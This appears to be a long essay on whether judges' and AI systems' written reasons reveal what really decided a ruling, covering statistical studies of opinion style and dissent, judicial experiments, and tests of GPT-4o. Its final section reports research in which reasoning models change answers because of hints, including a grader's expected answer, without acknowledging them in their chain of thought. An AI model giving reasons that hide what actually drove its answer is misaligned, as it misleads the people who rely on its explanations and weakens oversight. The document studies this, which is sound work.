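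Under the option of an opinion used only in deliberation, judges in the minority would put their argument in writing, and the majority would have to answer it before settling the final text. The minority's opinion would not be published. In September 2025 Martinel and Fouquet presented an experiment of this kind as a possible compromise. Agnès Martinel had chaired the working group, but the article argues for a trial and does not announce one. If the court tried it, the majority might well argue more fully, as Hughes did in *Blaisdell* when he added paragraphs, at Cardozo's suggestion, in view of Sutherland's dissent. Readers of *Blaisdell* can compare Hughes's opinion with the published dissent, but the French minority's text would stay secret, so outsiders could not check whether the majority had answered it.

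## Statistical studies of opinion length, clarity and dissent

Four famous rulings and one court's reform can't show how judges usually write. Political scientists and economists have studied opinions in the hundreds or thousands, mostly chosen without regard to whether anyone had complained about them. They measured features that might help or hinder someone looking for departures from the text, such as how hard an opinion is to read, how long it is, and whether a judge dissented. They did not try to identify the departures themselves.

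### Do judges write obscurely to avoid correction?

A long opinion can hide an interpretive step among other material, and judges might do this on purpose. In *How the Supreme Court Alters Opinion Language to Evade Congressional Review*, Owens, Wedeking and Wohlfarth (2013) argue that US justices do something similar. Congress can reverse the court's reading of a statute by passing a new law, but its members have little time and small staffs. When an opinion is hard to read, they need longer to work out what the court decided and whether they object. A majority that expects Congress to object therefore has a reason to write less readably.

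Owens and his colleagues tested this on a random sample of 529 majority opinions from 1953 to 2008. They measured readability with the Coleman-Liau index, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 5.88 × (letters ÷ words) − 29.6 × (sentences ÷ words) − 15.8

Longer words and longer sentences both raise the score. A text with five letters per word and 25 words per sentence scores 12.4, roughly the reading level of the last year of high school.

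They also needed a measure of how likely Congress was to object. They placed justices and members of Congress on one scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and identified the members whose agreement a new statute would need. If the middle justice of the majority fell between the most liberal and the most conservative of these members, at least one of them would probably resist any change, so the court faced no threat. If that justice was further left or right than all of them, the members could agree on a new statute, and the distance to the nearest member measured the threat. Political scientists disagree about whose agreement matters, so the researchers tried four versions of the measure. In three of the four, opinions were harder to read when the threat was greater. The difference was more than chance would easily explain, and was as much as a full school grade.

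Lempert (2022), in *On Separation of Powers and Obfuscation in US Supreme Court Opinions*, found a probable mistake in the sentence counts used by Owens and his colleagues. American opinions are full of abbreviations such as "U.S." and "F.2d", so a program that ends a sentence at every full stop will count far too many sentences. Owens and his colleagues reported 400 sentences in one opinion where Lempert's program found 99. Their score of 6.1 would make that opinion suitable for an eleven-year-old, while Lempert's score was 13.3. In the 25-word example above, counting four times as many sentences would lower the score from 12.4 to 8.9.

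Lempert adjusted his program to recognise legal abbreviations and repeated the test on 6,690 signed majority opinions from 1947 to 2012, nearly all that the court issued. Opinions still scored slightly higher under threat in all four versions, but the difference was not significant in any of them. In the version that accounts for the Senate filibuster, the largest possible effect in his data was about an eighth of a school grade. To see whether the original researchers had drawn an unlucky sample, he drew 500 random samples of 529 opinions from his own data. The strongest effect in any of them was a third smaller than theirs.

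Lempert also examined dissents in almost 3,000 cases, using twelve versions of the analysis. If justices try to influence Congress through their prose, a dissenter who would prefer a new statute to the majority's ruling should write especially clearly when Congress might act. Dissents did not become significantly easier to read in any version as the threat to the majority grew, and in seven they became significantly harder. The cases with a greater threat may simply have involved more complicated subjects.

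So there is little evidence that American justices write difficult prose to keep Congress from interfering. But the index measures only the length of words and sentences, and a judge can write short, plain sentences and still leave out the decisive premise. The index would also barely reflect the most striking feature of the old French form, which is that the whole judgment is a single sentence. If a judge wrote 200 words as one sentence instead of eight, the score would rise by only about one grade.

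Length is a more obvious obstacle. In a sample of Supreme Court cases discussed below, signed majority opinions averaged 4,308 words even when nobody dissented. That is about twenty times the length of the French judgment on the legacy to a mistress.

### Why a court might choose to be vague

Judges can also make a ruling hard to criticise by leaving its rule vague. In *The Value of Vagueness*, Staton and Vanberg (2008) tried to explain why judges would do this, given earlier evidence that officials are less likely to carry out vague rulings than clear ones. They attribute it to the court's relations with the politicians and officials who must act on its decisions. In their view, vagueness partly resembles delegation, as when a legislature leaves the details of a policy to an agency.

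Suppose a constitutional court finds that sick prisoners wait too long for treatment. It can order the government to provide a doctor within 24 hours, or within a "reasonable time". The choice involves several considerations:

1. A clear order makes disobedience easy to see. A government that cares about its reputation is then more likely to obey.
2. If the government is hostile enough to disobey anyway, everyone can also see that the court was powerless to stop it.
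3. A vague order protects the court from this embarrassment, because nobody can say for certain that the government disobeyed. But it also takes away the pressure to obey.
4. The judges may not know what delay is medically safe. A vague order lets people who know more decide.

An example with invented numbers combines the first three considerations. Suppose the court values obedience to a clear order at 10, open defiance at −10, and the partial improvement it can expect from a vague order at 3. If *p* is the chance that the government would obey the clear order, that order is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 0.65. The court will therefore write clearly if it thinks obedience is likelier than that, and vaguely if it doesn't, so two courts that read the constitution in the same way may still write differently.

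A vague rule makes a ruling harder to check against the constitution's text. If a ruling says prisoners must see a doctor within 24 hours, a critic can easily ask whether the constitution requires that, and it probably doesn't. A rule requiring treatment within a reasonable time is compatible with almost any provision on prisoners' welfare, so a critic has little to attack. The judges may then decide case by case what "reasonable" means. However, a vague rule may also be the most faithful reading of a vague text, so vagueness alone is not a sign that the judges have departed from it.

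Either form of judgment allows this kind of concealment, since a court can state a vague rule in one sentence or after forty pages of argument. Such a model can explain why vagueness might be useful, but we need data to find out how often judges choose it for this reason.

### The EU court's style and the defence from collegiality

Critics have complained for decades that the style of the Court of Justice of the EU conceals what really drives its rulings. In 2001 the legal scholar Joseph Weiler urged the court to "abandon the cryptic, Cartesian style" of many of its decisions and adopt the more discursive and conversational manner of common-law judges. The court's defenders, including the legal scholar Michal Bobek, admit that it can seem to assert its conclusions without arguing for them, but they say it has no choice because all the judges have to agree on one text.

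Frankenreiter, in *Writing Style and Legal Traditions*, notes that the two sides seem to make different assumptions about the court's history. Six of its original seven judges came from countries with a French legal tradition, but by the time of his study its 28 judges came from all the major European legal families. He analyzed the court's opinions computationally to test whether the French influence on its style had faded as the membership changed.

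If the French influence has lasted, Weiler's criticism is easier to accept, because the court may be keeping a habit it no longer needs. If the court has instead developed its own style, Bobek's defence looks stronger, because judges with no French habits to preserve would also have settled on terse judgments. But neither result would be decisive. New judges may copy old formulas to keep the case law consistent, and the court still deliberates in French. The stylistic features that a computer can compare are also distinct from a judgment's premises, so a court could lose every trace of French style and still leave out its reasons.

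Like the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the German Federal Court of Justice publishes no dissents, yet it argues openly, so judges can agree on one text without being cryptic. The need to agree may still make full argument harder in Luxembourg, where a case can involve many more judges, trained in different legal systems.

### What a dissent does to the majority opinion

Like the French supporters of separate opinions, Justice Scalia thought that the prospect of a dissent makes a majority work harder, and he called it "a sure cure for laziness". He also thought that a disproportionate share of the Supreme Court's badly reasoned decisions were unanimous.

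In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) looked for signs of this extra work in the length of majority opinions. They counted the words in 446 Supreme Court opinions from the terms beginning in 1963, 1980 and 1990, and in 1,025 published opinions of the federal courts of appeals, the level below, from 1989 to 1991. The Supreme Court averages in this table cover only signed opinions in orally argued cases.

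| Majority opinions | Average words without a dissent | Average words with a dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, one dissenting opinion | 4,308 | 5,041 |
| Supreme Court, two or more dissenting opinions | 4,308 | 6,177 |
| Courts of appeals, all cases | 3,354 | 4,733 |
| Courts of appeals, lower court reversed | 3,799 | 4,774 |
| Courts of appeals, lower court affirmed | 3,046 | 4,690 |

The differences are large, but a hard case gives the majority more to explain and the other judges more to disagree about. Epstein and his co-authors recognise that this could make opinions longer in cases with dissents even if judges never responded to each other.

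Suppose half of all cases are hard and half are easy. Judges write 6,000 words in a hard case and 3,000 in an easy one, whether or not anyone dissents. A colleague dissents in 20% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones. Opinions with a dissent would then average 5,400 words and opinions without one about 4,370. Dissents would seem to add about a thousand words, although they had no effect on length.

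The researchers tried to remove this problem by comparing similar cases. For the courts of appeals, they controlled for whether the court reversed the decision below, the type of case, the judges' caseload and a few other features. A dissent was still associated with about 1,380 extra words, almost exactly the original difference. But these features together explain only about a ninth of the variation in length, so the comparison leaves out most of what makes an opinion long, probably including much of what makes a case hard.

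For the Supreme Court, they used later citations to adjust for a case's importance. This measure is reasonable but imperfect, because a long opinion gives later judges more to cite, and a dissent may itself draw attention to a case. After the adjustment, a single dissent was associated with about 1,000 extra words in the majority opinion if the majority mentioned it. If the majority did not, the difference was under 300 words and could easily be chance. This fits the idea that majorities write more because they are replying, but it is also partly true by definition, since a majority that mentions a dissent spends words on it.

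Concurrences made no detectable difference to opinion length. This is a little surprising, because a concurring judge often rejects the majority's reasons, which are what someone looking for a departure most needs to examine. The researchers suggest that many concurrences merely add a point or criticise the dissent.

A longer majority opinion may still not answer the dissent's objection. In *Intracourt dialogue* (2020), Corley and Ward came somewhat closer to measuring whether majorities answer dissents by examining which dissents Supreme Court majorities cite and discuss. Majorities engaged more with dissents that were formally and logically argued, cited many of the court's precedents and had support from both ideological sides. They also engaged more with dissents that had a negative emotional tone and used adverbs, so they may have been replying partly to good arguments and partly to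 harsh language. A majority can also discuss a dissent at length without answering its best argument.

Comparing drafts of a majority opinion from before and after its author saw the dissent would give better evidence, because both drafts would concern the same case and its difficulty could not explain the change. Researchers could also check whether the new paragraphs answered the dissent's objection. Hughes's letter about the additions to *Blaisdell* gives this kind of evidence for one case.

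### Disagreements that stay private

Epstein, Landes and Posner think that judges often disagree without saying so, especially in the courts of appeals. A dissent takes time to write, makes more work for the majority, and may annoy colleagues whose votes the dissenter will need later. They call the resulting reluctance "dissent aversion".

They use a formula to separate the effect of this reluctance from the effect of the bench's size. If each of *n* judges independently has a probability *p* of voting for the party that appealed, the chance that the judges disagree is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Multiplying this by *d*, the share of disagreements that judges are willing to publish, gives the chance of a dissent.

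If each judge independently has a 70% chance of favoring the same side, three judges disagree in 63% of cases and nine judges in 96%. So the nine-member Supreme Court should have more dissents than a three-judge panel, but not vastly more. About 60% of its cases had a dissent, compared with about 8% of published decisions in the courts of appeals. The researchers conclude that court of appeals judges keep far more of their disagreements to themselves than Supreme Court justices do.

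That is plausible, but the formula gives the same result if the appeals are easier. If each appeal judge had a 97% chance of voting for the same side, three judges would disagree in fewer than 9% of cases, even if they published every disagreement. The Supreme Court chooses its cases, many of them because they are difficult, so this must explain some of the difference. The researchers reduced the problem by using published decisions, which tend to be the harder appeals, but they could not remove it.

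Their workload figures give some independent support. Across the twelve regional courts of appeals from 1990 to 2006, a 10% heavier caseload per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower. In the Fifth Circuit, judges dissented in 3.6% of cases from 1971 until Congress divided the circuit in the early 1980s, and in 1.7% afterwards. The researchers had expected smaller courts to discourage dissent, but found that the rising caseload explained the fall better. If judges dissent less because they are busy, readers of a busy court's opinions will get fewer warnings, however many departures the court makes.

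Some disagreements also disappear because the majority gives way. On a three-judge panel, a judge who can show that her colleagues are distorting a precedent can credibly threaten to embarrass them with a dissent. They may narrow the ruling or even change the result to prevent it. Epstein and colleagues infer that published dissents usually come from judges who could not show such a distortion and merely disagreed on a debatable point.

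If they are right, published dissents understate the value of letting judges dissent, because the most useful objections never appear in print. A published dissent is then also only moderate evidence of a departure, since the majority may have refused to give way because the accusation was weak or because it cared a great deal about the result.

### Who acts on a dissent

Courts rarely cite dissents. In the 206 Supreme Court cases with a single dissenting opinion, later Supreme Court opinions cited the majority opinion 7.8 times on average and the dissent 0.24 times, and they never cited 175 of the dissents. In a sample of 80 dissents from the courts of appeals, judges of the same court never cited 72. But these counts are a poor measure of exposure, because a lower court has to follow the majority whatever it thinks of the dissent, and the figures leave out lawyers, scholars and legislators.

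A dissent seems more useful as a signal to a higher court. Epstein and colleagues compared 650 petitions for review that the Supreme Court granted from the courts of appeals with a random sample of 705 that it refused, all from the 1986 to 1993 terms. After weighting the sample to reflect how many petitions the court refuses, they estimated that it granted 1.7% of petitions when no appeal judge had dissented and 9.0% when one had. They did not adjust for other reasons to take a case, such as disagreement between courts, but they note that studies that did so found a similar pattern.

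Dissents may also affect how lower courts apply the majority's ruling. England and Clark's *Minority Will* (2025) builds a formal model on this assumption. In the model, a dissenter puts effort into an opinion to win over the judges who will handle later cases, and the majority writes with that in mind. England and Clark give the example of Justice Stewart, who dissented alone in the early 1960s when the court ruled against official prayer and Bible reading in state schools. Later litigants took up his arguments about coercion and disadvantages to religion, and eventually won cases on religious displays and school funding. They also note that Justice O'Connor proposed a test for abortion laws in a dissent and the court adopted it nine years later.

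These examples show that a dissent can keep an argument available, but the later court may have agreed with it for political reasons. The Supreme Court abandoned O'Connor's test in 2022, after its membership had changed again. Adopting the test therefore did not prove that the earlier majority had misread the Constitution.

Congress sometimes answers a dissent more directly. In 2007 five justices held that Lilly Ledbetter had complained too late about unequal pay, because the 180-day limit ran from the original pay decisions, not from each smaller pay cheque. *Congressional Overrides, 1967–2011* (Eskridge and Christiansen, 2014) quotes Justice Ginsburg's dissent, which invited Congress to correct the majority's "parsimonious reading" of the statute. Congress did so in January 2009. According to SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the court, the study connects such corrections with invitations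 from the justices, even dissenting ones, among other circumstances.

It is hard to know how much the invitations matter, because justices are more likely to issue one when they think Congress will listen, and members may already dislike the ruling. Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford (2014), in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, argue that Congress is more likely to correct a decision the further it lies from the views of the members whose votes matter most. The Ledbetter case fits this explanation too. The bill first failed in the Senate, then passed after an election gave the Democrats the presidency and a larger majority.

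According to Judicature's *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides*, courts often go on relying on precedents even after Congress has overridden them. It recommends that judges begin their research with the words of the statute and only then turn to what earlier judges said about them. That would also help with departures from the statute's text that no legislature has noticed.

### A comparison within one court

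All these comparisons are between cases with a dissent and cases without one, so differences in how hard the cases are can distort them. A change in the rules on dissent would give researchers a cleaner comparison, because the new rules would apply to hard and easy cases alike.

Ireland made such a change. From 1941 its Constitution required the Supreme Court to give a single judgment when ruling on the validity of a statute passed under that Constitution, and barred the court from disclosing that any other opinion existed. In most other cases its judges could write separately. A referendum in October 2013 abolished the rule, except for bills that the President refers to the court before signing them.

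Researchers could compare rulings on statutes before and after 2013, and use the court's other cases to allow for general changes in how its judges write. If majorities began to state and defend more of their premises only in the rulings on statutes, the freedom to dissent would be a likely cause. But the same referendum also created a Court of Appeal, which complicates the comparison. The new court took over most ordinary appeals from 2014 and left the Supreme Court with fewer and probably harder cases, and the American figures suggest that a lighter caseload alone would bring more dissents.

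## Experiments on whether judges' written reasons reveal what decided the case

Researchers can't rerun a real case to find out whether the majority's printed argument is what persuaded it, but they can come closer in a laboratory by giving judges the same case and randomly varying one detail. If that detail changes the results and no judge mentions it, the written reasons are not faithful, meaning they omit part of what decided the case.

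A critic doesn't always need faithful reasons. She can test whether a rule follows from a text without knowing the judges' motives, and a judge moved by pity may still reach a result the law allows. But she also uses the stated reasons to choose which point to attack and to predict how the judges will decide the next case, and unfaithful reasons can mislead her about both.

### One war-crimes appeal, two defendants

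Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal. They chose a field of law that few judges know so they could vary the legal materials without arousing suspicion.

The experiment used a case based on that of Momčilo Perišić, Yugoslavia's highest-ranking general for much of the Bosnian War. He had organised men and weapons for the Bosnian Serb army, knowing that it committed war crimes. The only legal question was whether aiding and abetting a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it, or whether any substantial contribution is enough. The judges had short briefs from both sides, an agreed statement of facts, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision. They ticked a box to affirm or reverse the conviction, then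 typed brief reasons.

Spamann and Klöhn varied two things at random:

- **The precedent.** Some judges received *Vasiljević*, in which the tribunal's appeal judges had defined aiding and abetting as help specifically directed at a crime. Others received *Šainović*, in which the appeal judges had said that specific direction is not required. Neither settled the case. The definition in *Vasiljević* was a remark that the decision did not depend on, and *Šainović* concerned an officer in the same organisation as the perpetrators.
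- **The defendant.** He was either an unsympathetic Serb or a sympathetic Croat, with a different life story and attitude. None of this matters in law.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors who answered a survey had expected the precedent to have more effect than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

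A gap of 45 points implies that at least 45 in every hundred judges would have voted differently if they had been assigned the other defendant. But with only about sixteen judges for each defendant, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 80 points. The experiment also can't identify which judges were affected, because each judge decided the case only once.

Sympathy may have made one side's legal argument look stronger to these judges, who could then sincerely report that argument as the one that persuaded them. Someone reading a single opinion couldn't tell that the same argument would have failed for a less likeable defendant, because the opinion would look legally respectable. The reader would have to compare many decisions in similar cases to notice.

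The size of this effect probably doesn't carry over to other kinds of case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy. They also varied the law, and found at best weak evidence that it influenced the decisions or that a precise rule constrains judges more than a vague standard does. This second experiment is uncomfortable in a different way, since neither the law nor sympathy explains much of how the judges voted.

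### The same appeal in other countries

Chinese courts offer an even clearer test of written reasons, because the Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, except for its own Guiding Cases. It had issued only 92 of these by December 2017. In earlier surveys, most Chinese judges said that precedent played little or no part in their decisions.

Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the war-crimes appeal to 48 judges in Zhejiang province. They added a third precedent that strongly favoured the defendant. It was the tribunal's real decision to reverse Perišić's conviction, with the names and some of the facts changed. The number of judges who upheld the conviction was as follows:

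| Precedent | Unsympathetic defendant | Sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly against him | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
| Weakly for him | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| Strongly for him | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

Sixty per cent of the judges with the strong precedent reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those with the weak ones. The computer also recorded what the judges read. They spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statute. Although 68% opened the precedent first, only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

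The American judges therefore wrote about a precedent that had no detectable influence on them, and most of the Chinese judges did not mention a type of source that influenced them. In both countries the reasons followed local custom about what a judge may properly cite, as they did at the old Cour de cassation.

The Chinese result depends heavily on the ten judges who received the strong precedent, and the researchers later said that assigning so few was a mistake. Of these ten, five of the six judges with the sympathetic defendant reversed, but only one of the four with the unsympathetic defendant did. Sympathy may have influenced these judges too, but the numbers are much too small to tell.

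In 2021 Spamann and a larger team published *Judges in the Lab*, which extended the experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The judges also chose a prison sentence after seeing a legally irrelevant figure that was short, medium or long. Such a figure is called an anchor because people's estimates tend to stay close to it. Across all seven countries the researchers could barely detect an effect of precedent, and they estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics and of the anchor.

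Common-law and civil-law judges did not differ in how they used the documents or in the reasons they wrote, although there were differences between individual countries. An earlier summary, *The ICTY Experiment* from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, had claimed that only the written reasons conformed to the clichés about each jurisdiction. The published results don't support that claim for the division between common law and civil law.

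Published judgments, by contrast, follow the court's house style. Spamann, Kunstreich and Lieberknecht, in *The Reasons Highest Courts Give*, compared contract judgments by the highest courts of England, France and Germany from the 1880s and from 2007 to 2016. If any court stood out, it was the French one, while the English and German courts differed from each other only in degree. Most of the German judgments from the 1880s already cited and distinguished precedents.

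The single-sentence judgment was therefore a convention of certain French courts, not of civil-law judges in general. The discursive opinion may also be partly a convention. In the 2016 experiment, the American tradition of full argument about precedent was evident in the American judges' reasons but not detectable in their votes.

### When judges write their reasons first

The American judges in the war-crimes experiment gave their verdict before their reasons and could not change it afterward. In actual cases, judges often start writing before they have committed themselves, and some change their minds. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, quotes the American judge Patricia Wald, who wrote that judges sometimes change the result partway through writing because "it just won't write".

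Zhuang Liu, a legal scholar, tested 145 judges in Zhejiang to see whether writing has this effect. In the case he gave them, three men rob a woman in her car and escape on a motorcycle. She chases them, hits the motorcycle and fatally injures one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or committed manslaughter. Some judges also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money came from a bribe, for which she would face a separate trial. The bribe had no bearing on self-defence.

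Liu told some judges to decide at once, others to write their reasons first, and others to wait for a minute before deciding. Their average prison sentences, in years, were:

| Procedure | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The irrelevant bribe added more than fifteen months to the sentence when judges decided immediately, but only about four months when they wrote their reasons first. Judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions, averaging 64% compared with 72%. Liu suggests that writing made them doubt their first reaction.

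The sample is small for six groups of judges. The reduction from writing reasons first is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and none of the differences in conviction rates is significant. Liu checked that writing hadn't simply pulled all prison sentences closer together. In a theft case, he told some judges that the thief had a recent conviction, which under Chinese law should increase the sentence. The conviction added roughly a year under all three procedures.

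Another experiment in the same dissertation bears more directly on departing from a text. In the case the judges were given, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hits a pedestrian, who loses a large sum in earnings. The law required him to pay in full, but sympathy for him favoured a lower award. Judges who wrote their reasons first awarded an average of about 183,000 yuan, compared with about 138,000 for those who decided first. Having to justify the result seems to have moved the judges who wrote first towards what the law required.

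*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) directly examines this conflict between formal rules and justice. According to a summary on a Bar-Ilan University page, judges who give written justifications tend to follow the formal law more and their sense of fairness less. In a separate study described on the same page, an instruction to follow the text's plain meaning significantly reduced the influence of sympathy. A stated method may therefore constrain the decision itself, as well as help critics.

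These results support Neuberger's claim about explaining a decision in writing for the public, but only the part about writing. Liu told one group of judges that law students in Beijing would discuss their decisions and reasons without knowing who had written them. In that group, 16 of 25 judges awarded full compensation, compared with 18 of 29 who expected no readers. This comparison gives no sign that an audience made a difference, but the test is weak because anonymous judges had little to fear from the students.

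The one-minute wait worked about as well as writing, so the benefit may come from thinking again before deciding. If so, a court can get it without publishing anything. French reporting judges, who write their papers before the vote, may have had this benefit even when the court published a single sentence. The experiments are therefore a good argument for making judges write before they decide, but they provide little evidence about how much of that writing should be published.

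Who writes the reasons also seems to matter. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published version of Liu's research, added an experiment in which judges left the reasons to someone else, as many American judges leave drafting to their law clerks. Delegation reinforced the judges' biases.

### Finding legal reasons for a biased result

Writing reasons before deciding reduced the effect of the bribe but did not eliminate it. If a judge is still biased after writing reasons, those reasons give a legal justification for the biased result. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) studied how Chinese judges justify such results. They first confirmed that irrelevant facts influenced the decisions, then showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the outcome. Judges rarely revealed the real influence when they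 knew they should have ignored it.

In one of their cases, a landlord hands over a property late and the tenant claims compensation. Judges awarded the tenant more when the landlord was described as having bad character. A judge could defend a higher award without mentioning character by interpreting the contract more strictly, taking a generous view of what the tenant had lost, or deciding that the case called for a different rule on damages. The bias could enter through either premise in the scheme of text, rule and facts.

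This is close to Troper's suspicion that reasons mask the power of the person deciding, but the experiments show only that judges can find respectable reasons for a result that something else helped to produce. They don't show that judges usually do this, or that the reasons are bad.

A longer opinion is therefore not necessarily a more accurate account of what caused the decision. More space lets a judge set out more premises for critics to test, but it also gives her more room to build a case for a result she already prefers. None of these experiments compared long opinions with short ones. The participants worked alone for an hour or so, typing brief notes about invented or adapted cases, with no colleague to object and no party whose life depended on the outcome. A judge who spends months on an opinion and has to answer a dissent might discover the real source of her view or hide it more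 thoroughly.

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a court in Shenzhen, China, that may be the first in the world to use a language model systematically to write opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect judges to keep working in this order. They warn that it may reinforce what judges already believe, although their own experiment with judges gave mixed evidence.

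In Shenzhen, the model writes its first draft after the judge has chosen an initial result, and it has no access to her thinking, so the draft can't record why she chose that result. If she changes her mind when she reads it, the draft has had some influence on the decision. Otherwise the court can publish a detailed and well-argued opinion that played no part in the decision. The length of an opinion used to be a sign that someone had spent time on the case, but it no longer guarantees that.

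### GPT-4o hears the appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the American version of the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, the opposite of the result with the judges. They tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a human judge, but none worked.

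GPT-4o instead resembled law students. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had run the same experiment on 91 students at leading American law schools and found that they were influenced by the law and not by sympathy. Posner and Saran remark that most people would not consider those students qualified to be judges. They leave open whether the model's closer attention to the law made it a better or worse judge.

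That depends partly on what one thinks judges should do. If experienced judges soften the law for defendants who deserve it, a model that never does so lacks something valuable. But the defendants in this case differed in ways chosen to be legally irrelevant, and few people would defend upholding a conviction because of a man's nationality or manner.

Posner and his collaborators have continued this work, and the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a series of such experiments. Researchers have also given language models Klerman and Spamann's accident case. As in the original experiment, they counted every departure from the law as an error, but they conceded that some departures may not be lawless. When the law is a standard such as "reasonable care", a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion the standard gives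 her. A model that always gives the expected answer would score well even if it never used discretion where it should.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its behaviour is weak evidence about any model a government might choose today. The experiment also tested only two possible influences. A model that ignores the defendant's character may still respond to the order of the briefs, the wording of its instructions or a preference its developer trained into it. Finding out whether its stated reasons would reveal such influences requires separate, direct tests of its explanations.

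Even a perfect record in this experiment would not show that a model is faithful to a founding text. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o "formalist", and a passage quoted by the American bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) explains that they mean "in the sense of following precedent". The war-crimes appeal shows how different that is from following a text:

- **T**: a person who aids and abets a crime is responsible for it (article 7(1) of the tribunal's statute)
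- **R under *Vasiljević***: the help must be specifically directed at the crime
- **R under *Šainović***: the help need not be specifically directed at the crime

Both versions of the experiment use the same statute, but the two precedents interpret it in contradictory ways. A decision-maker that follows whichever precedent it receives will therefore derive opposite rules from the same words. If the statute has one correct reading under the tribunal's method of interpretation, at least one of those rules departs from it. A change of answer counts as attention to the law in this experiment, so the results can't distinguish a model that understands the statute from one that adopts the latest reading of it.

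Following precedent may still be part of the method a court says it uses, and a court that ignored its own decisions would be unpredictable. But following precedent is more dangerous with a constitution. Coan and Surden (2025), in the University of Colorado Law Review, list what makes constitutional interpretation distinctive, including the age of the text, the difficulty of amending it and its "glittering generalities". Such broad phrases leave more of the rule to earlier rulings. An AI interpreter that reliably followed those rulings would repeat any misreading in them, and might truthfully give the precedent as its reason.

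Researchers could better test fidelity by giving the model a constitution and a precedent that plainly contradicts it. They could vary how authoritative the precedent looks, record when the model stops following the text, and check its reasons for any acknowledgment of the conflict. They would need to settle beforehand what the text requires under the chosen method, which is easier with an invented constitution than a real one.

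## Experiments on the reasons language models give for legal rulings

It would take an AI interpreter almost no extra work to publish a full written argument with every ruling, because many language models already write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A critic could search it for the premises that lead from the legal text to the rule, much as Lasser did with the French court's internal papers. But the chain of thought would mislead her if it left out something that changed the answer, as the judges' reasons in the war-crimes experiment left out the defendant.

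Models are easier to test than judges in one respect. A researcher can ask the same model a question with and without an extra detail and see whether the detail changes the answer, whereas each of Spamann and Klöhn's judges decided the appeal only once.

### Adding a hint to the question

The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a particular wrong answer.
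3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

The score is the share of cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. *CRoS* (2026) tightens the test by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. It also avoids multiple choice, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

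*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who biased their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned the cause. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young's account of their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

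Young then tested twelve open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, including several released between late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 multiple-choice questions from academic tests and six kinds of hint, five of them in writing. The written hints changed about a third of the answers, 10,276 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in each of these cases and judged whether it presented the answer as depending on the hint. Claude judged that it did in 69.7% of the cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

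Most of the large apparent improvement over the 2025 figures may come from differences in method. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. Comparisons within his own study are safer. The newer DeepSeek model disclosed more than R1, and the newer of two Qwen models disclosed 68.3%, against 56.3% for the older one, but two pairs are weak evidence of a trend.

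The disclosure rate also depends heavily on how it is measured. Young's other method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and referred unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this method counted 97.3% of cases as disclosed, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. A chain of thought can mention the professor in passing and then present the answer as the result of an independent calculation. The Toulouse specialists met the same problem when French judges cited a precedent without using it in their argument.

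The kind of hint also made a difference:

| Hint | Disclosed when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
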